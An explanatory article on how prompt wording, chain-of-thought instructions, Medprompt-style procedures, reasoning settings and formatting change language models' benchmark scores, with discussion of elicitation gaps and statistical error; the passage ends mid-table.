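# How prompt quality changes the measured capability of language models

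## What a benchmark score measures when the prompt is part of the test

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to measure what these models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its main use is to compare models. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the share of problems for which it produces the right number.

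An evaluator presents each benchmark problem in a prompt, which here means all the text the model receives before it answers: instructions, examples, the question itself and the required form of the answer. The same model can score differently on the same questions under two prompts that a human reader would take for the same request. A published score therefore measures the model and the prompt together, although leaderboards often list the score with only the model's name.

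### How a benchmark run works

A benchmark run repeats the same steps for every question. Software inserts the question into a template and sends the result to the model, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A script then looks for the answer in the model's response, compares it with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. The score is the average of these marks.

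A script that looks for digits on the last line will mark a correct answer of "sixty" as wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part. Evaluators can instead ignore the written answer and look at the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. They then mark a multiple-choice question as right if the correct letter gets more probability than the others. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on one of the main methods for training chat models, this method is more common for models that have only completed their first stage of training and have not yet learned to reply in a question-and-answer format.

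Every step leaves room for choice. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, concludes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that differences in set-up and model access make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The Decoder, reporting on the same work, wrote that four popular evaluation libraries differ in prompt wording and temperature even on GPQA Diamond, an established set of graduate-level science questions.

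The style of the prompt is a further choice. Here are five ways of putting one question, whose answer is 60:

| Way of asking | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A clinic sees 14 patients an hour for 3 hours, then 9 an hour for 2 hours. How many patients is that? Reply with the number only. |
| Few-shot | 6 shelves with 8 books each: 48. 5 trips with 7 boxes each: 35. 14 patients an hour for 3 hours, then 9 an hour for 2 hours: |
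| Chain-of-thought | A clinic sees 14 patients an hour for 3 hours, then 9 an hour for 2 hours. How many patients is that? Work it out step by step, then write the number on the last line. |
| Reasoning model | A clinic sees 14 patients an hour for 3 hours, then 9 an hour for 2 hours. How many patients is that? |
| Model in a harness | You may run Python code up to five times. A clinic sees 14 patients an hour for 3 hours, then 9 an hour for 2 hours. Save the total number of patients in answer.txt. |

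Zero-shot prompting gives the model no worked examples, while few-shot prompting gives it a few to show the task and the expected format. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write intermediate steps before the answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this without being asked. A harness is the software that runs a model on a task and supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits.

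Intermediate steps matter because a language model makes one pass through its network per token, so each intermediate token gives it another pass before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that a model of the usual design cannot solve many problems with several dependent steps if it has to answer at once. "Reply with the number only" therefore limits the computation the model can do as well as fixing the format. With a reasoning model, the evaluator controls this computation by setting whether reasoning is on and how many tokens it may use. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

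### Three scores that share a name

Let S(m, p, b) be the long-run share of questions like those in benchmark b that model m would answer correctly under prompt p. People may use "the model's score" to mean any of three quantities.

The fixed-prompt score is S(m, p₀, b), where p₀ is one prompt the evaluator chose. It is useful for comparing models because every model gets the same text. HELM, Stanford University's public leaderboard, has used one instruction template per task. But a template may happen to suit one model better than another.

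The ceiling score is the maximum of S(m, p, b) over all prompts p in a stated set P. The set may also include other methods, such as tools or repeated attempts. The ceiling score is the one to use for bounding risk. If the worry is that somebody will use a model to break into computers, the relevant performance is what a skilled and persistent person could get out of it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, even defines a capability evaluation as something that yields an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve.

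The user-average score is the mean of S(m, p, b) over the prompts a stated group of users would write, with common prompts counting for more. It predicts how good the model's answers will be when that group uses it.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model scores 52% with a hasty one-line question, 60% with the benchmark's own template and 68% with a prompt that an expert spent a day on. Nine users in ten write the hasty question, and the tenth writes a prompt as good as the expert's. The fixed-prompt score is 60%, the ceiling over these three prompts is 68% and the user average is 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 68, or 53.6%. A news report could correctly print any of the three.

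Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, drew a similar distinction after testing 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions. They proposed using the best score across paraphrases for a developer who will build one good prompt into a product, and the average for someone who cares about robustness. The choice can change how models rank. On LMentry, a benchmark of simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA scored about the same as models built on T5 with their best prompts, but lower on average. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports both figures, and *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) offers a way to estimate the full spread of scores over 100 or more prompts from a limited number of runs. None of this gives the average score for real users' prompts, though. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write their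 paraphrases and then removed the incorrect ones, whereas real users forget things, add things and sometimes ask a different question.

### The elicitation gap and the gap between user and model

Elicitation is work done to get the best performance from a model, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score reachable with a stated amount of elicitation. In the invented example, the gap is 8 points for one expert-day of prompt writing.

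A benchmark score should come with a statement of how much elicitation, or effort to draw out the model's abilities, went into it, because the gap between measured and achievable performance has no fixed size. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim for the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They concede that some further improvement is always possible and that nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. The gap can be large. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a computer security case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. With new software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt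 and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A better-worded prompt alone is unlikely to have produced that improvement.

Two other gaps are easy to confuse because both involve ordinary people getting poor results. The first is between novice and expert prompt-writers. An evaluator can measure it without live users by collecting prompts from both groups, running the model on them and scoring its outputs. The second is between a user's final answer and that of the standalone model, which receives the task directly from the evaluator. Measuring this gap requires scoring what the user decides after talking to the model. Poor prompting is only one cause of this gap. A patient may get a worse reply after leaving out a symptom, but may also get a correct reply and not believe it.

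Suppose the users in the example reach the right answer 45% of the time, 15 points below the standalone model's score under the benchmark's template. Their prompts account for 6.4 of those points (60 minus 53.6), and the other 8.6 are lost after the model replies. Users can reduce that second loss by catching the model's mistakes, and if they catch enough of them, their final answers will be better than the replies they received. Finding out whether the model helped requires an uplift study, an experiment that compares people with and without a model on the same tasks. Shah and colleagues consider such studies most useful where other tests give little idea of how helpful the model would be to different people.

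### Why a failure proves less than a success

In psychology, construct validity is the link between a test and what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues define it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match. A prompt can weaken construct validity by adding demands unrelated to the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output formats, which can themselves be hard for a model to produce.

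Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models, citing an experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank. One version of the test put "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" into a prompt and asked the model which was better. The other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The direct comparison often gave better results, so some of the failures came from the demand for an explicit verdict. Millière and Rathkopf also cite Lampinen, who re-examined a finding that people beat models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had worked zero-shot. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

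For assessing risk, a model has a capability if some prompt within reach of the people one worries about gets it to do the task reliably. One working prompt is therefore enough to show that the capability exists, but a failed prompt doesn't rule it out, because another might work. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. This is hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's definition, which requires an upper bound, though Redwood Research itself calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The two positions are closer in practice, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need consider only what people can elicit. Failing to find a capability after a large effort doesn't prove that the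 model lacks it, but may be enough to base a decision on, whereas failing with one hasty prompt is not.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing a single test does not prove that a model has a capacity, just as failing one does not prove that it lacks it. A pass may reflect luck or memorised answers. Luck is easier to rule out, because a model that guesses among four options gets about 25% right and will hardly ever score above 32% over 400 questions. Ruling out memorisation requires new questions, since the existing ones may have been in the training data. The prompt must also not contain the solution, which is a real risk when an expert writes the hints.

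*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A model that succeeds only under one peculiar prompt would fail this test. The standard is sensible for a product that strangers will use, but wrong for assessing danger, because an attacker who has found a single working prompt can reuse and share it.

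### Sampling error and the price of picking the best prompt

So far S has stood for a true long-run value, which a run can only estimate because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share s of n independent right-or-wrong questions correct, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured and the true value) is √(s(1 − s)/n). For 400 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 points. With fresh questions each time, 95% of runs would score between roughly 55% and 65%. Many published comparisons rely on smaller differences than that. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

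Choosing the prompt with the highest score adds an upward bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and their errors are independent. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 64.6%, or 4.6 points above its true accuracy. The evaluator will then report a gain from prompt engineering where there was none.

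The real bias is smaller because all 20 prompts are tested on the same 400 questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores together, so it doesn't determine which prompt scores highest. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 3.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 2 points at 0.8.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompt optimisers, programs that search for instructions and examples that raise the score on practice data. It ran them with eleven small open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Using the same questions to pick the winning prompt and to report its score gave a result 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value on average, depending on the subject and the optimiser. Part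 of that excess arises because the reference value gives weight to several good prompts, while the winner's score reflects only one. Even so, the excess could reverse the comparison between the default and optimised prompts. For Yi-1.5 in mathematics, the default prompt's value was 19.6% and the optimised version's was 19.3%, but the winner's reported score was 21.4%.

To avoid selection bias, an evaluator can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the reason for this split differs from the usual one in machine learning. The model learns nothing from the questions while an evaluator compares prompts, so the bias comes from the selection alone. For a ceiling score, the split removes only the overestimate, and a search over too few prompts will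 still leave the estimate too low.

It is less clear how much this inflates published scores. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting, and found that most reported scores lay above the median over plausible prompts. The paper's explanation is that a developer may, without bad faith, report the prompt that worked best during development. Language models' scores on GPQA show less sign of inflation. Epoch AI found that most of the scores developers reported agreed closely with its own independent runs.

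## Step-by-step instructions and expert-built medical prompts, 2022 to 2026

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) reported that a small change to a few-shot prompt could triple a model's score. The change was to include the working in each example, where earlier prompts had given only the question and the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the score of the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

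These models are long out of date, but the case is still useful because researchers have repeated the comparison on later generations. Readers can follow a large prompting gain from its discovery until developers had trained most of it into the models.

### Eight worked examples and one sentence

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary prompt includes only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps before it, that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then answers the new question in the style of the examples.

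Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same gain without any examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then prompted the model again with the question, its reasoning and a request for the final answer in a form that a script could read.

The two papers' GSM8K scores, in percent, were as follows:

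| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with working | No examples | No examples, "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | – | – |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3 175B (text-davinci-002) | 15.6 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | – | – |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | – | – |
| LaMDA 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | – | – |

Small models gained nothing or got worse. Wei and colleagues report that these models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often gave no answer the script could find. Even large models gained very little or lost accuracy on problems that needed only one operation.

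Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different sentences on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, where GPT-3 scored 17.7% with no added sentence. It scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think" and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!". The sentence had to encourage reasoning, but scores still ranged from 45.7% to 78.7% among the nine that did. Selection bias from picking the best of 16 sentences is small compared with the 61-point gain.

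Some of the other gains in the paper are largely due to a poor baseline. The Coin Flip task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone, so guessing should be right about half the time. GPT-3 scored 12.8% without the added sentence and 91.4% with it. A score so far below chance suggests that many replies weren't usable answers. When Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with "The answer is", the scores were 53.8% and 87.8%, and the gain fell from 79 points to 34. The same change turned a 42-point gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, into a 2-point loss, but it barely affected the gain on GSM8K.

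Results also depended on who wrote the examples. Google's LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% on a version of the coin task with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50% for the ordinary prompt. In a preliminary experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried and failed to write examples that worked, but a third wrote a chain of thought that let the model solve the task perfectly. If the team had consisted of only the first two, it might have reported that the model could not reverse a list. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's score under standard prompting is only a lower bound on what it can do.

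### Why written steps help, and why mostly in mathematics

For the clinic that sees 14 patients an hour for 3 hours and then 9 an hour for 2 hours, a model that must answer immediately has to do two multiplications and an addition in a single pass through its network. If it first writes "14 × 3 = 42", it can read the 42 in every later pass, so it only has to work out 9 × 2 and then 42 + 18. Writing out the steps gives the model extra passes and a place to keep intermediate results. Longer problems get more passes because they take more steps to write down.

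Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects on GSM8K by changing what the model wrote:

- *Dots.* The model wrote a row of dots as long as the necessary equation before it answered. This did about as well as the ordinary prompt.
- *Steps after the answer.* The model gave its answer first and its reasoning second. This also did about as well as the ordinary prompt, so the benefit does not come merely from reminding the model of relevant knowledge.
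- *Equation only.* The model wrote an equation with no words. This helped little on GSM8K, though it did help on problems of one or two steps.

The dots show that extra passes alone are not enough for a model of this kind. The passes may still be necessary, since nobody had trained these models to use dots as scratch paper. The equations failed because, without sentences, the model had trouble translating a story into arithmetic. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the second. Asked for an equation alone, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. When it wrote sentences, it worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half, for a total of 9.

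The researchers then read the reasoning behind 50 of LaMDA's correct answers and found it sound in 48. In 23 of 50 wrong answers, the reasoning was nearly right except for a calculation error, a misplaced number or a missing step. Correcting the arithmetic with an external calculator raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a larger model, only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so most of its errors had other causes.

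In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined how far the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting extend beyond arithmetic, using 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. It raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning (tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, which a program could do), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

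Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Exceptions included StrategyQA, on which 10 of the 14 models improved, and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries and similar puzzles, on which 6 improved. Both require combining several facts, and StrategyQA was designed to reward breaking a question into steps.

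To find out why chain-of-thought prompting helps with mathematics, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. For GSM8K, the model first wrote a Python program to solve the problem. It then either stated the program's result immediately or worked through the program step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program. Writing the program accounted for little of the gain. Working through it step by step helped much more, and running it in the interpreter did better still in most cases. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore partly a substitute for a tool that does the calculations, and an evaluator who wants the best mathematical performance should give the model such a tool.

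Many commonsense questions have no comparable steps to carry out. Kojima and colleagues give the example of a question about where to find a well-used toy car. With the added sentence, GPT-3 reasoned that a toy car is in a child's room and a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house". The answer key listed "child's room", which GPT-3 chose without the sentence. With the sentence, its accuracy on this benchmark, CommonsenseQA, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

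The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on the baseline, which changed between 2022 and 2024. GPT-3 tended to answer a plain question immediately. By 2024, as Sprague and colleagues note, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps for reasoning problems by default, so the researchers had to tell models to answer immediately to measure a difference. Their gains, which reach 66.9 points on GSM8K, therefore show how much performance drops when models are told to skip the steps. Somebody who simply typed in the question would already have had much of the benefit. Medical tests often use the same contrast. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), the direct prompt limits the answer to "just the letter", while the chain-of-thought prompt includes two instructions to think step by step.

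### How Medprompt works

By 2023, researchers were asking whether a general model needed specialist training to answer medical questions well, or only a better prompt. The usual test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in the prompt. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra training on medical questions, scored 86.5%. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that a prompting procedure called Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model.

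Medprompt is a program that builds and runs prompts. It works like this:

1. *Writing the reasoning.* GPT-4 receives practice questions, separate from the test, and writes its reasoning and an answer for each. The program compares the answer with the key and throws the question away if they differ, since the reasoning is then probably bad.
2. *Choosing similar examples.* For each test question, the program uses an embedding model to find the five practice questions closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers.
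3. *Shuffling the options.* The program puts the test question's answer options in a random order, and GPT-4 reasons its way to an answer. This happens five times, with a new order each time.
4. *Voting.* The program takes the answer that came up most often.

Shuffling the answer options counters a known tendency of models to favour certain positions, such as the first option, whatever it contains. When the order changes on each run, votes caused by this preference spread across different answers, while votes based on medical knowledge still go to the same one. Voting then amplifies the model's most common answer. If a model gets a question right in 70% of independent runs, at least three of five runs will be right 84% of the time, but at 30% that figure drops to 16%. Voting therefore helps overall when a model is usually right but unreliable, and it can't correct a mistake that the model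 makes consistently.

Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the gain on MedQA. Model-written reasoning added the most, 3.4 points. Worked examples and shuffled voting added 2.2 points each, and choosing similar examples added less. Because the parts overlap, each gain depends on the order in which they were added, and voting might have added more if it had come first. Nori and colleagues consider the figures reasonable approximations. Raising the number of examples to 20 and the votes to 11 brought the score to 90.6%, about five more correct answers, but cost much more.

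Medprompt did not require a doctor's input. The earlier Med-PaLM work had used reasoning that clinicians wrote by hand. Nori and colleagues compared those examples with ones GPT-4 wrote itself, using otherwise similar prompts with five fixed examples and no voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the clinicians' reasoning and 86.9% with its own. Its explanations were longer and went in smaller steps. Nori and colleagues suggest that these may have suited the model better, or that the experts' reasoning contained assumptions that did not hold for every question. Medprompt draws on expertise in building prompts, and it also worked in other subjects. On eight further exams, in fields including law, accounting, philosophy and nursing, the average gain over a zero-shot prompt was 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical benchmarks.

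To guard against the winner's curse, the researchers set aside 20% of every benchmark and did not look at it until they had finished. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest, so selection bias doesn't explain the gain.

The 90.2% is best read as an estimate of the highest score GPT-4 could reach using a set of practice questions with known answers and five long calls for each test question. A medical student typing the same question into a chat window in 2023 had neither the practice set nor the repeated calls.

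### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

The amount of computation used per question became a subject of public argument in December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini Ultra model. Google advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, the first above the estimate for human experts, and set it beside 86.4% for GPT-4. OpenAI had published the GPT-4 score, using five examples in the prompt and one answer per question. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question. It took the majority answer if enough of them agreed, and otherwise used the single answer the model gave without random sampling.

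Google's technical report also contained the results for both models under each method:

| Model | Five examples, one answer | 32 chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead by 2.7 points under the first method and behind by 2.7 under the second. Critics objected that the advertised comparison used Gemini's best method but a simpler one for GPT-4. Google could fairly reply that it also tested GPT-4 with the same 32-chain method, as its report shows, and Gemini still scored higher. But Google chose that method, and it may not have been the best one for GPT-4.

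Microsoft researchers soon used an extended version of Medprompt to raise GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.1%, retaking the lead by less than a tenth of a point. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/14,000), or 0.25 points. The lead was therefore too small to rank the models, but the exchange did show that prompting methods could change either model's score by more than the gap between them.

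### When the model reasons without being told

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write a long chain of thought before replying. Some of Medprompt's developers then tested whether their methods still helped. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) reported that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a simple zero-shot prompt, nearly 6 points above GPT-4 with Medprompt.

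The o1-preview model also did better on new questions. The researchers built a benchmark of 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the cutoff date of o1-preview's training data. On this benchmark, o1-preview scored 98.2% with the simple prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.7% with Medprompt. The older GPT-4 Turbo kept its lead in clinical knowledge, one of MMLU's medical subjects, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

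Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of prompting, because the models differ in other ways too. The more informative experiment tried the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview, with three runs of each:

- Five worked examples lowered the MedQA score clearly. Across all the benchmarks, examples had mixed effects and did harm on average.
- A tailored prompt, which described the exam and told the model to think deeply, helped slightly.
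- Shuffled voting helped on every benchmark.

This fits what each part did. Examples helped GPT-4 partly by showing it how to reason, which o1-preview had already been trained to do. Voting reduces random errors, which reasoning models also make. Nori and colleagues suggest that the similar examples may have confused the model. They also warn that o1-preview may have reached the highest score MedQA allows, since Google researchers had found wrong labels, missing information and ambiguous wording in some of its questions. Near that limit, even a helpful prompt can raise the score only slightly.

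Prompts could still affect how long o1-preview reasoned. One told it that there was an emergency and that speed mattered more than careful analysis, while another told it to take as much time as it needed. The second produced more reasoning tokens and generally better scores. Both prompts asked for only the answer. That instruction would have severely restricted GPT-4, but for a model that reasons before its visible reply, it restricts only the format of the reply.

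Developers have since turned this into a setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, and Gemini has a similar control. GPT-5 could also send a request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on its complexity. Two benchmark runs with identical prompts can therefore involve very different amounts of reasoning. But the settings have also made clean experiments easier. As *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out, Qwen3, a Chinese model, has a switch for its thinking mode, so researchers can compare results with thinking on and off without changing models.

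Better performance also cost more. On the full MedQA, GPT-4o scored about 88% with worked examples for about $5, and about 92% with Medprompt for $50. A majority vote over five o1-preview answers scored about 96% for $500. A hospital or company with a limited budget might reasonably have stayed with the older GPT-4o and Medprompt.

### The Wharton test of "think step by step"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the step-by-step instruction in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and eight models, three of them reasoning models. Each model answered every question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told it to think step by step, another told it to answer directly, and the third gave no instruction about reasoning.

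Among the models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step instruction usually raised average accuracy over direct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained most, between 11 and 14 points, while GPT-4o-mini's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit was smaller when compared with a prompt that gave no instruction, because several models already wrote out steps unasked. The reasoning models gained little even over direct answers. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3 points each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3.

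The repeated trials also showed that step-by-step prompting could make a model less consistent, which an average score hides. The model could solve more hard questions some of the time but make occasional mistakes on easy ones. For some models, the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 trials fell. Someone who needs a model to be right every time could therefore prefer a prompt without step-by-step instructions, even if its average score is lower.

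With the instruction, the reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to reply, and the others took 35% to 600% longer. For the reasoning models, the gain in accuracy didn't justify the extra time. Three points on 198 questions is about six questions, and the 25 repetitions reduce the noise from the models' random sampling but not the uncertainty from using so few questions.

GPQA is a demanding science exam with four options per question, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work, but it fits a wider trend. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested prompting methods on successive versions of models that had no special reasoning training. From one version to the next, results with standard chain-of-thought prompting worsened by 13.8% for Mistral-Large and 0.8% for GPT-4o, but improved by 1.9% for Qwen2.5. The paper proposes that ordinary training in following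 instructions may already have taught newer models to reason in steps, making a request to do so redundant or even disruptive.

### Where prompts still help or harm newer models

A more elaborate prompt can do worse than a simple, redundant one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared a simple step-by-step instruction with a list of rules, including one against using common sense or outside knowledge. On GPT-4o, the rules seemed to help. In one GSM8K problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With the simple instruction, the model subtracted the absent guests twice and got $18. With the rules, it took the sentence literally and got the correct answer, $24. On GPT-5, Khan found that the same rules made the model too literal, and it scored 94.0% with them, compared with 96.4% with the simple instruction.

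Khan's evidence is weak. The GPT-4o comparison used 100 problems, so the rules' lead of 97% to 93% is a difference of four problems, and each problem was run only once. The model name given for GPT-5 includes a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. But the last comparison covered 1,317 problems, and a difference of 31 problems is harder to attribute to chance, whichever model produced it.

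Other tests of recent models found no prompt that was best for all of them. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompts improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini's decline coincided with a sharp rise in replies that gave no solution or asked for clarification. An evaluator who saw only the score could wrongly attribute the decline to weaker planning.

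*Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes* reports similar failures in recognising links between infections and later illness. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the average of its accuracy on true and on false links, from 0.81 to 0.68, and 25.8% of its replies with that prompting were invalid. The balanced accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, stayed at 0.71. Llama-3.1-70B accepted more false links, and the share it correctly rejected fell from 0.56 to 0.26.

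Worked examples helped most of the reasoning models in the infection study, the opposite of what Nori and colleagues saw in o1-preview, and gave the general models no consistent benefit. The results may differ because a licensing exam needs little explanation, while "link" in the infection study could mean several things, and examples show what counts as one. If so, examples will remain useful to reasoning models on tasks with unusual definitions, even when the models need no help with the reasoning.

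Parts of Medprompt have also remained somewhat useful outside exam questions. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) tested them on several stages of a clinical case with three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three did worst at choosing relevant diagnostic tests, and the prompts helped substantially there, except that randomly chosen examples did not help Gemini. The comparison left out the final diagnosis because the models almost always got it right with a basic prompt. Choosing similar examples did not consistently work better than choosing them at random.

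Leading models now score so high on written medical exams that a better prompt can add very little. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) worked with the institute that sets Germany's exams and used 7,485 restricted-access questions. Models are less likely to have seen such questions in training, whereas an earlier check had found 99% of MedQA's test questions in a public collection of training text. With a prompt that asked for only the letter of the answer, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 98.0% and 99.6% on the questions without images. Students averaged 71% in the first of the two exams and 75% in the second.

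Medprompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score by 8.8 points by removing almost half of its errors. If a new prompt removed the same proportion of GPT-5.4's errors on the second German exam, the score would rise by less than one point. A small gain on such an exam is therefore not evidence that prompting has stopped working. Scores have more room to improve on questions with images, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.5% in the first exam, compared with 99.3% on text alone.

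Models also have room to improve on the hardest text questions. Cirkel and colleagues selected 323 questions from the second exam that at least two of the leading models had got wrong. On these, GPT-5.4 scored 79.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.2%. An evaluator could use such a set to compare prompts, but would have to rerun the original prompt too. Some questions are in the set because a model got them wrong by chance, and it would get a few of those right on a second attempt with the same prompt.

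## Changes of wording, format and assigned role

Asking for written steps changes how a model works through a problem. Replacing a colon with a space can also change the model's score, even though a human reader wouldn't care about the difference. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*.

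"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" uses a set of rules to generate equivalent layouts of the same prompt, varying its separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. It compares ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. For LLaMA-2 models, the gap was at least 15 points on a fifth of the tasks and reached 76 in one case. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

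Even if layout had no effect, chance alone would produce an average gap of up to about 5 points between the best and worst of ten layouts on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance may therefore explain much of the median gap of 7.5 points, but not gaps of 15 points or more.

Mizrahi and colleagues did the same with whole instructions, using around 200 paraphrases per task. These are some of the most striking pairs from the two papers:

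| Model | Change in the prompt | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
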